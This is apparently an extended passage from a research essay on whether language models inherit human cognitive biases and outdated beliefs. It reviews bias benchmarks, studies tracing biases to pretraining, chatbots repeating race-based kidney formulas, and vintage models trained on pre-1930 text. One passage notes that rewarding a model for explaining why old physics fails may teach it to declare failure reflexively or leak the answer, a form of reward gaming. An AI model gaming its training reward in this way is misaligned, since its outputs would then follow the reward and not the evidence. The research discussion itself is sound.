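What a language model learns by imitating human reasoning probably depends a good deal on the kind of reasoning people write down. A published proof usually leaves out the dead ends, so it doesn't show how to recover from a mistake. Rough work does show this when someone notices a mistake and goes back. A model can learn from such work to catch the sorts of mistakes that people catch, but not necessarily the ones they miss.

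### When the record contains the correction

A modern corpus contains refutations of many old errors, as noted in the first section. This casts doubt on Premise 3, that nothing in the imitated material lets a system correct the errors in it. An imitator could come to use these refutations in at least three ways.

The simplest way to get correct reasoning from an imitator is through context. The p(y) in the cross-entropy formula is the probability of a continuation given everything before it. Suppose that 70% of all texts about positive mammograms get the probability wrong, but 95% of those in statistics textbooks get it right. An ideal imitator would then continue a textbook passage correctly 95% of the time and most casual discussions incorrectly. Developers could fine-tune the model to give the textbook answer by default, provided they know which writers to trust.

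A model may also favour better sources without anyone selecting them, because people often write most about the subjects they know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection and derive a condition for it. With two experts, a and b, an imitator can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well each expert would answer a question, g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over questions. In words, the expert who writes more about a question must tend to be the one who answers it better. This allows even an imitator at temperature 1 to beat its best source, which is impossible when every expert is equally likely to write about everything.

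One experiment tested this with simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the models became almost perfectly accurate, and accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. The wrong facts again appear to have been random replacements, so the task was easier than a real case in which a few specialists are right and many people share the same misconception.

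The third way is to combine facts from different sources. If one writer knows who a woman's employer is and another knows where that employer was born, a model could work out where the woman's employer was born, which neither writer could have done alone. In the same study, a larger model, with one billion adjustable numbers, answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose above 60%. This gives some support to the idea that a model could find a contradiction that none of the writers it learned from had noticed. But the researchers had removed all false statements from this experiment, and the questions needed only two steps.

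All three routes have limits when the old view outnumbers its correction. If 50 articles repeat a medical finding, 2 report that the journal has retracted it, and nothing in the context favours either group, an ideal imitator repeats the finding about 96% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it mentions the retraction only about once in 600 attempts. The same model could still answer correctly when asked whether the journal retracted the study, because that question resembles the beginning of the 2 articles, but a user would have to suspect the error to ask. Developers could give more weight to the retraction notices during training, but they too would need to know that the finding was wrong.

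Errors that no one has noticed are harder still to correct. If every source makes the same mistake, choosing a different context or expert doesn't help, and taking the most common answer only makes the mistake more certain. Combining facts can correct it, but only if the record contains the right observations and the rules needed to interpret them. By 1900, the record included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had reported in 1859, and astronomers' attempts to explain it by an unseen planet. An imitator of that record could have repeated both, but it would have had to come up with Einstein's later explanation itself.

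## Human biases measured in language models

If language models copied human thinking as closely as the ideal imitator in the last section, they would make people's typical errors about as often as people do. Researchers now test this with experiments similar to those psychologists have spent decades designing to bring out these errors. The results partly support premise 2. Most models show some human biases but lack others, and a few of their biases seem to be the opposite of human ones.

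### How researchers score a bias

Researchers test a language model for bias by asking the same question twice, because many decisions have no correct answer to compare a single answer with. The control prompt describes the decision neutrally, and the treatment prompt adds a detail that should not change the answer. If the answers differ systematically, the added detail has influenced the model.

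Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote pairs of control and treatment prompts for 30 biases. They placed each pair in 200 management scenarios with five variations, which makes 30,000 tests. One test of anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen, has the model play a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company. The manager must decide how much testing equipment to devote to a new procedure, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The control prompt asks only for a level, while the treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%.

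Suppose the model chooses 50% in the control and 70% in the treatment. In its simplest form, the score is

m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and k is either 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. A high anchor pulls people's estimates up, so k is −1 here and the score is −(50 − 70)/70 ≈ 0.29. A model that gave the same answer both times would score 0. One that went down from 50% to 40% would score −0.2.

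A single score means very little. Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that chose its answers at random. Its average score on each bias was about zero, as expected, but the average size of its scores, ignoring the sign, was 0.54, larger than for any of the real models. A researcher who measures only the size of the shifts will therefore count some noise as bias.

The wording of the tests also allows other explanations. A model told to suppose it is a manager may write what a typical manager would choose, in which case a biased answer could be an accurate portrayal. The model might also treat the 74% as a hint about what is normal, much as Gigerenzer argued that people read hints into the Linda problem.

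At least one of the tests has a more basic problem, which is that it can count the better choice as bias. To measure loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, Malberg and colleagues offer a choice between a sure gain of *a* and a gamble with equal chances of winning λ*a* and losing *a*. They set λ above 2 and count a consistent preference for the sure gain as bias. But the gamble is worth (λ − 1)*a*/2 on average, which is more than *a* only if λ is above 3. If λ is 2.5, for example, the gamble is worth 0.75*a*, so the sure gain is the better option.

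### From GPT-3 to the large surveys

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) summarises the early work. Binz and Schulz gave classic psychology problems to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and found several human-like errors. Hagendorff and colleagues then reported in 2023 that intuitive biases found in earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that the content of logical arguments influenced language models, as it does people. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid but sounds acceptable to many people, while hardly anyone would accept the same argument with "dogs" in place of "roses".

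The improvement in ChatGPT was not general. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models available in 2024, and every one was clearly biased on at least some of the 30 measures. The average scores were 0.41 for framing (being swayed by how a prompt describes the same facts), 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. On two measures, the models were strongly biased in the opposite direction to humans. For example, people show status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, but the models tended to favour change. More capable models were not clearly less biased.

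*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models to test for eight biases. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of the answers were consistent with a bias. Larger models tended to show less bias. Adding detail to the prompt reduced most biases, but it made models more likely to attribute people's behaviour to their character.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Knipper and colleagues classified each answer as biased or not without comparing it with the answer to a neutral version of the question. One of their illustrations describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in a dress shirt. They count it as biased to guess that the person in the shirt is the therapist. But electricians surely wear overalls more often than therapists do, so Bayes's rule supports that guess.

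### Tracing biases to the pretrained model

These surveys show which biases a finished model has, but not which stage of training produced them. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of the stages by experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*.

The researchers used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the training data. Each model had its own instruction dataset, a collection of requests and good responses for fine-tuning. OLMo's was Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and T5's was Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on both datasets. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, for a total of 12 fine-tuned models.

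They then scored these models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues. If biases came mainly from instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar scores. If biases came mainly from pretraining, models with the same starting point should have similar scores instead. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
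|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

In the first three rows, swapping the instruction data made little difference, while swapping the pretrained model made a lot. Loss aversion shows the opposite pattern.

Itzhak and colleagues compared all 32 biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and measuring how well the points grouped together. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 for models grouped by pretraining, 0.028 for models grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by pretraining was significantly better than chance, although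 they also found a smaller effect of the instruction data in a finer analysis of individual scenarios.

So the pretrained model mattered more, but a score of 0.104 still means that the groups overlapped considerably. Models fine-tuned from different pretrained models were on average only about 12% further apart than models fine-tuned from the same one. Chance also had a large effect on some biases. Three copies of OLMo that differed only in their random seed scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, so a study that fine-tuned one copy could have reported a strong bias in either direction.

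The researchers found the same pattern in six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral. The silhouette scores were 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for instruction data.

### Whether human text is the cause

The experiment doesn't establish that models pick up cognitive biases from the human text used in pretraining, because "pretraining" here covers everything that distinguishes one pretrained model from another. OLMo and T5 were trained on different text, but they also differ in size and architecture, and T5 learned by filling in missing passages instead of always predicting the next token. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike, which makes architecture a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but none of these comparisons changes the text alone. Itzhak and colleagues mention a more direct test, pretraining the same model on different collections of text,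 but they call it costly and unrealistic.

The scores before fine-tuning are also inconclusive. Itzhak and colleagues report three bias scores for each of two pretrained models, and five of the six scores were within 0.04 of zero. After the developers' own fine-tuning, the scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.53. To explain the change, they propose that pretraining leaves a "latent bias", which fine-tuning then brings out.

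But the pretrained models may have been unable to answer the questions. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, OLMo scored 28.6% before fine-tuning and T5 scored 23.0%, where guessing would score 25%. A model that chooses nearly at random gets a bias score near zero, whatever it has learned from human text.

The direction of the biases is stronger evidence against the idea that models simply inherit human biases. Both models learned from large amounts of human writing, yet after the developers' fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias for valid arguments and OLMo scored −0.32. If both had inherited the human bias, both scores would be positive. Of the 32 scores for the developers' version of OLMo, 8 are clearly in the human direction, 3 are clearly in the opposite direction, and 21 fall within the range that Itzhak and colleagues treat as noise. T5 has at least 13 in the human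 direction, still less than half.

### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

Psychologists often attribute biases such as anchoring to quick, intuitive judgement, which slower thinking can correct. Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. If these traces work like careful human thought, longer traces should reduce bias.

Kraishan tested this on 30 items from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. The study covered seven models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Within each family, Kraishan compared answers given with reasoning to answers from a version without it. Kraishan ran every prompt ten times on each model at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

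The average size of the bias was slightly larger with reasoning in all four model families. The overall difference was 0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), on a scale where the reasoning models scored around 0.3. This is too uncertain to show that reasoning makes bias worse, but it makes a large benefit unlikely on these items.

The models also reasoned less than Kraishan intended. The settings allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude used 620 on average at the highest setting, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. Kraishan could not turn reasoning off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so each was compared with a different model. The cleanest evidence therefore compares no reasoning with a few hundred tokens of it. Most of the models are from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 might behave differently.

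*Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether models' estimates shift according to which side of a threshold would be "bad". In a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning went with lower bias on 8 of 9 questions. But the paper warns against concluding that the reasoning reduced the bias. Most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side, and starting there may itself have led to a less biased answer.

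Reasoning can make smaller models more biased. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears in a list. Asking models to explain their reasoning before choosing increased this bias in three of four models with eight or nine billion parameters. In Gemma 2, for example, the estimated bias rose from 0.72 to 2.13. In the fourth model, the bias changed direction and became stronger.

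More targeted remedies have had mixed results. Kraishan told models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but the average dropped by only 0.015 from 0.163, and the change was not statistically significant.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing instructions on three older models and a more invasive method on two of them, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. The instructions worked well for opinion questions, where the models had chosen the first option nearly 80% of the time, but accuracy fell by 4.4% on judgement problems such as anchoring.

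Activation steering, the more invasive method, changes the network's internal activity while it produces an answer. The researchers compared this activity under prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that discouraged it, and subtracted the average difference. This reduced bias by 26% to 32%. But changing the activity in random directions worked almost as well, with a gap of only 1.6%, so the researchers may not have found anything specific to the biases. Steering for judgement problems also lowered Qwen's average score on other tasks by 19 percentage points.

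### Biases that run backwards

Surprisingly, Kraishan found that only anchoring ran in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163. Framing averaged −0.336 and loss aversion −0.586. Confirmation bias (favouring what one already believes) and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) were also negative in all seven models. The sixth bias, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, was close to zero.

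With just five items per bias, the reversal is statistically reliable only for framing. Results varied so much across the loss aversion items that the confidence interval runs from −0.914 to 0.031. Calling the same model ten times on the same item helps measure that item precisely, but it doesn't show whether other items would give the same result.

The signs of Kraishan's scores may also be wrong. The formula from Malberg and colleagues subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer and multiplies the result by k. Kraishan's formula subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, but the paper describes applying the benchmark's k "as specified". If Kraishan did not reverse the sign of k, a shift in the human direction would appear as a negative score. That would explain why framing and loss aversion are negative in Kraishan's results when they averaged 0.41 and 0.33 in the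 earlier survey.

A simple sign error should have reversed anchoring too, unless the anchoring items were scored differently. The benchmark also has a longer formula that measures how far each answer is from a reference value. If the anchoring items use that formula, with the anchor as the reference value, k would have a different meaning for them and could have kept the right sign. Kraishan has published the data and code, so another researcher could check this. Until someone does, the reversals are weak evidence about how models behave.

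An ideal imitator of people's decisions would not show a reversed framing effect. If some of the reversed effects are real, one possible explanation is Kraishan's suggestion that developers trained models so heavily to sound rational that the models now overcorrect.

Copying could still produce some reversals, because people write about how to make decisions as well as making them. Economics textbooks teach students to compare average payoffs. A model that imitated the textbooks would accept favourable gambles that most people refuse, and would score as the opposite of loss-averse. It would still be imitating human text, but it would have learned the recommended method instead of the common error.

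None of this affects the finding of anchoring bias in both Kraishan's study and the earlier survey. The bias appears in so many models that anyone who doubts they inherit it from humans needs another explanation, though inheritance alone doesn't explain why OLMo barely showed it.

### Causes other than copying

Bias can also come from later stages of training. An earlier study by Itzhak, Stanovsky and others (2024) found that fine-tuned models had biases that were weaker or absent before fine-tuning. People may write biased examples for the fine-tuning data, in which case the model would still be copying humans. In preference training, people compare answers and reward the ones they like, so a model could also learn habits that the judges like but no one demonstrated.

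In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo-3-7B thousands of requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" at each stage of its training. The model gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 attempts for 17.8% of the requests after pretraining, 35.8% after fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

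Nearly all of the increase came from habits that disappeared when the researchers put the same question in an everyday setting. Habits that persisted in that setting rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. This fits the finding that pretraining has a lasting influence, while later training mostly adds behaviour that depends on the wording. The study is relevant to the classic human fallacies only by analogy, because always naming the monarch butterfly isn't one of them.

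Something similar may happen with political judgements. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examined which side models take in international conflicts and traced the bias to post-training, contrary to the usual assumption that it comes from the pretraining text.

Familiarity with the tests could also distort the results in either direction. A model's training data probably includes many accounts of the Linda problem and explanations of why the popular answer is wrong, so the model could repeat the correct answer without having learned to apply the conjunction rule elsewhere. It could also have learned from psychology books that people move towards an anchor, and produce that pattern when a prompt looks like an anchoring experiment. Malberg and colleagues' new scenarios make it harder to recall an exact answer, but they keep the familiar structure.

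Researchers could separate these explanations by training a model on a corpus that leaves out all writing about cognitive biases but keeps ordinary human decisions. If the model still showed anchoring, the psychology literature could not be the source. They could then skip preference training to see whether the result changed. This would be expensive for the same reason as the experiment that Itzhak and colleagues ruled out.

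### Medical advice that experts have withdrawn

The evidence that a model copied an error from humans is stronger when the error is so specific that the model would be unlikely to arrive at it another way. Medicine has examples that are also relevant to Silver and Sutton's warning about expert answers.

Doctors use a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. If the formula gave 18 for a patient who was not Black, it would give 20.9 for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. In the United States, patients can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate is 20 or lower, so the adjustment could delay a Black patient's transplant. In 2021, a task force from two American kidney organisations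 recommended a new formula that doesn't use race.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial chatbots nine questions, five times each, to test whether they still gave outdated medical advice based on race. All four gave some answers based on discredited ideas about race, though not on every attempt. Some answers to a question about kidney function used a race adjustment and justified it by claiming that Black people have different muscle mass.

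Medical writers had long given the same justification, so copying is a much more natural explanation here than for a shift in a budget estimate. The models also gave these answers about two years after the task force's recommendation. An imitator would do this if old papers and online calculators greatly outnumbered the correction, as in the retraction example in the last section. But these models are now several generations old, and developers may have fixed such well-publicised errors since.

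The researchers could recognise the mistakes only because medical experts had already changed their minds. A similar test in 2010 would probably have used the 2009 formula for its answer key, so the race adjustment would have counted as correct. Today's tests would likewise miss any error that experts still share.

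## Models trained only on old texts

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. Testing one is the closest we can come to running Silver and Sutton's thought experiment. Old texts make the test possible because we know many of the errors that experts shared a century ago, while nobody can list the ones today's experts still share. If the model repeats the mistaken science of its period, that supports premise 2. If it can reason its way out of that science using only the old texts, that is evidence against premise 3.

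The existing models cover only part of the thought experiment. Far too little writing survives from 5,000 years ago to train a language model, and most projects use English text from the eighteenth century onwards. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a rare exception, a model trained on classical Chinese.

### Why a modern model can't just pretend

Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1900 would be much cheaper than training one only on old texts. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a typical instruction, which tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. This changes the context in which the model answers, but not the numbers that training has already set in its network. In *History LLMs*, the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that modern models "cannot forget", and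 compare them to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot un-know the war that followed.

The problem is worst when later knowledge bears on a question only indirectly, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments*. A model asked to pretend that it is 2019 and forecast next year's airline traffic might not mention the pandemic but still give a suspiciously low number. Similarly, a modern model playing a physicist of 1890 has already read which of the period's unsolved puzzles turned out to matter, so if it "discovered" relativity, it would probably be remembering it. Fine-tuning a modern model on old books doesn't solve this either, according to work from 2025 that *Lüshi-1840* cites.

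Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a modern model on work published after its training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with scientific papers and found that every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the newer ones. This suggests that some of the models' success on older papers came from training on them, though the newer papers may also have been harder. This method, too, would miss any error that scientists still share.

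### How vintage models are built

The largest vintage model described so far is talkie-1930, presented in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). Its developers collected English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, a cutoff they chose because older works are in the public domain in the United States. They used software to turn scanned pages into text and a filter to look for word sequences that did not belong to the period. They then trained the network from scratch in the usual way.

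In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a smaller model with an earlier cutoff. They made their own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because a ready-made one would contain pieces of modern vocabulary. Because their corpus was small, they went through it about two and a half times in training.

The table compares these two models with Ranke-4B, a family of models that Göttlich and colleagues trained with several cutoff dates, and GPT-1900, which Michael Hla built. The last two columns give scores that Luo and colleagues measured on ARC, a multiple-choice test drawn from school science exams. Guessing would score about 25%.

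| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Tokens of text | ARC, easy set | ARC, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Ranke-4B | about 4 billion | 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 22 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |

For comparison, Qwen3-4B, a modern model about the size of Ranke-4B, scored 77.4% on the easy set and 51.6% on the hard one. Some questions may require knowledge that the vintage models could not have, but the vintage models are weak by current standards.

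A cutoff date also gives little indication of how old most of the text is. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) summarises an essay that makes this point about talkie, whose texts are not all from 1930. Most of TypewriterLM's corpus dates from the nineteenth century, and 98% of it comes from a single collection of library books. Papers from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, make up 0.13% of the corpus. A model with a 1913 cutoff is therefore a poor stand-in for a physicist of 1913.

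Developers then have to teach the model to answer questions, and ordinary fine-tuning examples would bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues made their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule. If V(p) is the set of words in an old passage p, and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this", an answer based on that passage may use only words in

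V(p) ∪ A.

So a model can't learn to explain inheritance with the word "gene" from a passage that doesn't contain it. But the rule covers only the answers. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the first thousand questions, and people then checked them.

### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions concerned things that nobody knew in 1930. When the researchers removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

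They suspect the rest comes from differences in subject matter and poor transcription. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

The comparison doesn't separate ignorance from error. A model that has never read about penicillin lacks knowledge, while one that gives the wrong cause for a disease may have inherited a mistake. The remaining gap could include some inherited mistakes, because the filter removes only questions that people in 1930 could not have answered. They could have answered a question about the number of human chromosomes, for example, but many would have said 48, the accepted figure from the 1920s until 1956, instead of the correct 46.

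The twin loses its advantage when the questions come from texts of the period. In *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues collected 866 questions from English texts published between 1831 and 1930. They measured whether each model gave a higher probability to an authentic answer than to wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie was right 44.0% of the time and its twin 34.1%. On questions that asked for a missing phrase or sentence, the scores were 39.5% and 18.2%.

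This is good evidence that a model's answers follow its training text, since the architecture and amount of computation were the same. It is also the closest thing here to a measurement of inherited belief, because a "correct" answer is one that a period source gave, so a superseded theory can count as correct. But the published categories don't separate superseded theories from facts that still hold, such as the capital of France.

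Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the resemblance. The conversational version of talkie scored only 25.1% on knowledge and inference. When Underwood and colleagues had models write their own answers, the vintage models also did worse than leading commercial models, which were trained on texts about later events but write much better.

### What is known about outdated answers

The best-established result about vintage models is that a training cutoff limits their knowledge. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, measuring essentially the training penalty described earlier, averaged over the length of each description. The penalty rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in vintage models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, while the modern model Llama-3.1-8B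 showed comparatively little change. These results don't show how vintage models would answer questions that people of the period got wrong.

Nobody seems to have systematically measured how often vintage models repeat superseded beliefs about physics, medicine or heredity. Göttlich and colleagues write that models like theirs reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably, but their article gives no figures. Hla's *GPT-1905*, published under the name mhla, describes a related model whose knowledge includes Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon. That description does not measure how often the model gives wrong answers.

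The remaining evidence is anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, and expressed doubt that there would be a second world war. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that a user got it to predict another world war in 1936, and also that the sun would stop shining by 1999. As the conflicting answers about war show, a few conversations are weak evidence, because a model that draws its answers at random can give different forecasts to different people, and users tend to share the funniest ones.

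The account of imitation given earlier does make some testable predictions. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, published in 1866, until 1900. A corpus that ends in 1913 therefore contains only about 13 years of writing by people who took Mendel seriously, and much more by people who held other theories. The same corpus would contain decades of medical writing that blamed diseases such as cholera on bad air. As in the retraction example, an ideal imitator would often repeat the older views, but it should do much better when continuing a medical textbook from 1910. If TypewriterLM did not show this pattern, that would be surprising given premise 2.

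### Getting beyond the period's ideas

Silver and Sutton also argue that a model could not escape such beliefs without contact with the world. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing something close to this by seeing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as he did in 1915.

A success would refute the strong claim, because the model would have gone beyond its period without making any new observations. A failure would show much less, because thousands of physicists had the same record in 1911 and almost none of them were close to Einstein's theory. The model would have a head start, since by then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. But he published in German, and talkie and TypewriterLM were trained on little besides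 English.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail at this kind of discovery. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he argues that Newton's theory had passed nearly every test before Einstein replaced it. A system that learns by correcting its prediction errors would have had almost no error to correct, and could have explained the oddity in Mercury's orbit with an extra planet, as astronomers did. An agent that ran its own experiments would have faced the same problem. If Zahavy is right, a model's failure on the Hassabis test would not show that lack of feedback was the cause.

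Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) proposed a broader version in *The Einstein Test*, which covers transformative scientific discoveries. In a later version of the proposal, an expert committee chooses a past breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and gives the system only the knowledge that preceded it. The system may request experiments. A team of people supplies the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them; otherwise, the system has to suggest another approach. This allows a form of grounded feedback that the Hassabis test leaves out.

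### Hla's experiment

Hla tried something like this on a small scale by giving GPT-1900 observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, to see whether it would produce new explanations for them.

One of them was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact it releases more electrons, and their maximum energy depends on the light's frequency. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers energy in packets of size hν, where h is a constant and ν is the frequency, so that

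K = hν − W,

where K is the maximum energy of an escaping electron and W is the energy it needs to get out of the metal. A model could respond to the evidence by admitting that the wave theory fails, by suggesting packets of light, or by deriving the equation. Only the last two go beyond nineteenth-century physics, and only the equation would allow a precise test.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one version of the model. After the main pretraining, Hla continued training it on physics texts, fine-tuned it on physics examples, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about why its old physics could not explain an observation. This version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one did better. He had picked the point in training with the highest score, which tends to inflate the result. The score also combines many answers, so it doesn't show how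 often the model proposed a new idea instead of just rejecting an old one.

Hla judges the model too small for meaningful reasoning. The ARC results support this view, since the base model did no better than guessing on the hard set of school science questions.

Using reinforcement learning to reward a model for explaining why old physics fails may also teach it to declare failure whenever someone shows it an observation. If the scoring favours answers that resemble modern physics, the training can pass on part of the answer. Hla also chose the observations knowing they mattered, whereas physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles.

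A programming test gives some independent evidence of how far vintage models can go beyond their sources. Levine and colleagues showed them a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models managed only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions. The success might also be luck, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

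### Why the results are hard to interpret

A vintage model might fail to make a discovery because it inherited its period's assumptions, which is Silver and Sutton's explanation. But talkie would probably fail to discover general relativity even if it had inherited no false assumptions, because it is small and was trained on badly transcribed text. A modern model with the same ARC scores probably couldn't discover a new theory of gravity either.

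Success would also be hard to interpret, because text from after the cutoff can leak into the training data. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Newer transcription software can insert modern facts that were not on the page. Despite the filtering, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and its output included some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A few pages about Einstein could spoil the Hassabis test in the same way.

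Hla's experiment may have this problem. He acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that his standard base model, trained on 22 billion tokens, "includes some post-1900 data". The version that scored 0.58 seems to be built on that model, since its description also mentions a base trained on 22 billion tokens. Hla has built a separate series of models and tried to exclude all post-1900 text from their training data.

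Modern influence can also come in through fine-tuning. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. After this process, an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in lists, as today's chatbots often do. If the judge also preferred answers that fit modern science, the training would have made talkie look more modern than its sources. The researchers hope eventually to use vintage models as judges, which would be closer to the thought experiment, where the experts of the day approve the answers.

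### What a decisive test would need

A better test would use accurate transcriptions and include the German and French scientific literature. It would also need a much larger model. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be a large improvement, but it might still be too weak, because the original ChatGPT often struggled with university physics.

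To tell whether the model failed to discover relativity because of the period's ideas or because it was too weak, the researchers could train a second model of the same size on a corpus that also included the theory. If the second model could not use relativity to solve problems, the first model's failure would not be evidence that it had inherited the period's assumptions. The two models would otherwise have to be as similar as possible. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available modern model differs from a vintage one only in its training cutoff.

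The test should include puzzles that the old theory solved as well as those that overturned it. When astronomers noticed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, they were right to keep Newton's laws and look for another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. A model that abandons Newton's laws for both kinds of puzzle has learned to reject old physics, which is much less useful than learning when to reject it. The model should also have to choose its own best answer, because if it writes 10,000 theories and a modern physicist recognises the correct one, the physicist has done an important part of the work.

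Testing premise 5 would require comparing three copies of the same model. The first would have only the old texts, the second would also receive written reports of later experiments, and the third could request experiments and see the results. If the first copy succeeded, the old texts alone would have been enough. If the second succeeded where the first failed, that would support the loose reading of grounding, on which reports from the world are enough. The test would support Silver and Sutton's strict reading, that an agent has to act in the world for itself, only if the third succeeded and the other two failed.

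## What feedback needs in order to correct a belief

Of the three copies of the model in that test, only the one that can request experiments would get feedback on its own ideas. Feedback is information about an answer or action that the learner receives afterwards and can use to do better. Silver and Sutton expect feedback to overturn inherited errors, but some kinds can't.

### Where feedback comes from

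Suppose an AI system proposes a recipe for a stronger alloy. It could get feedback from at least five sources:

- Prejudgement: a metallurgist reads the recipe and says whether it looks promising.
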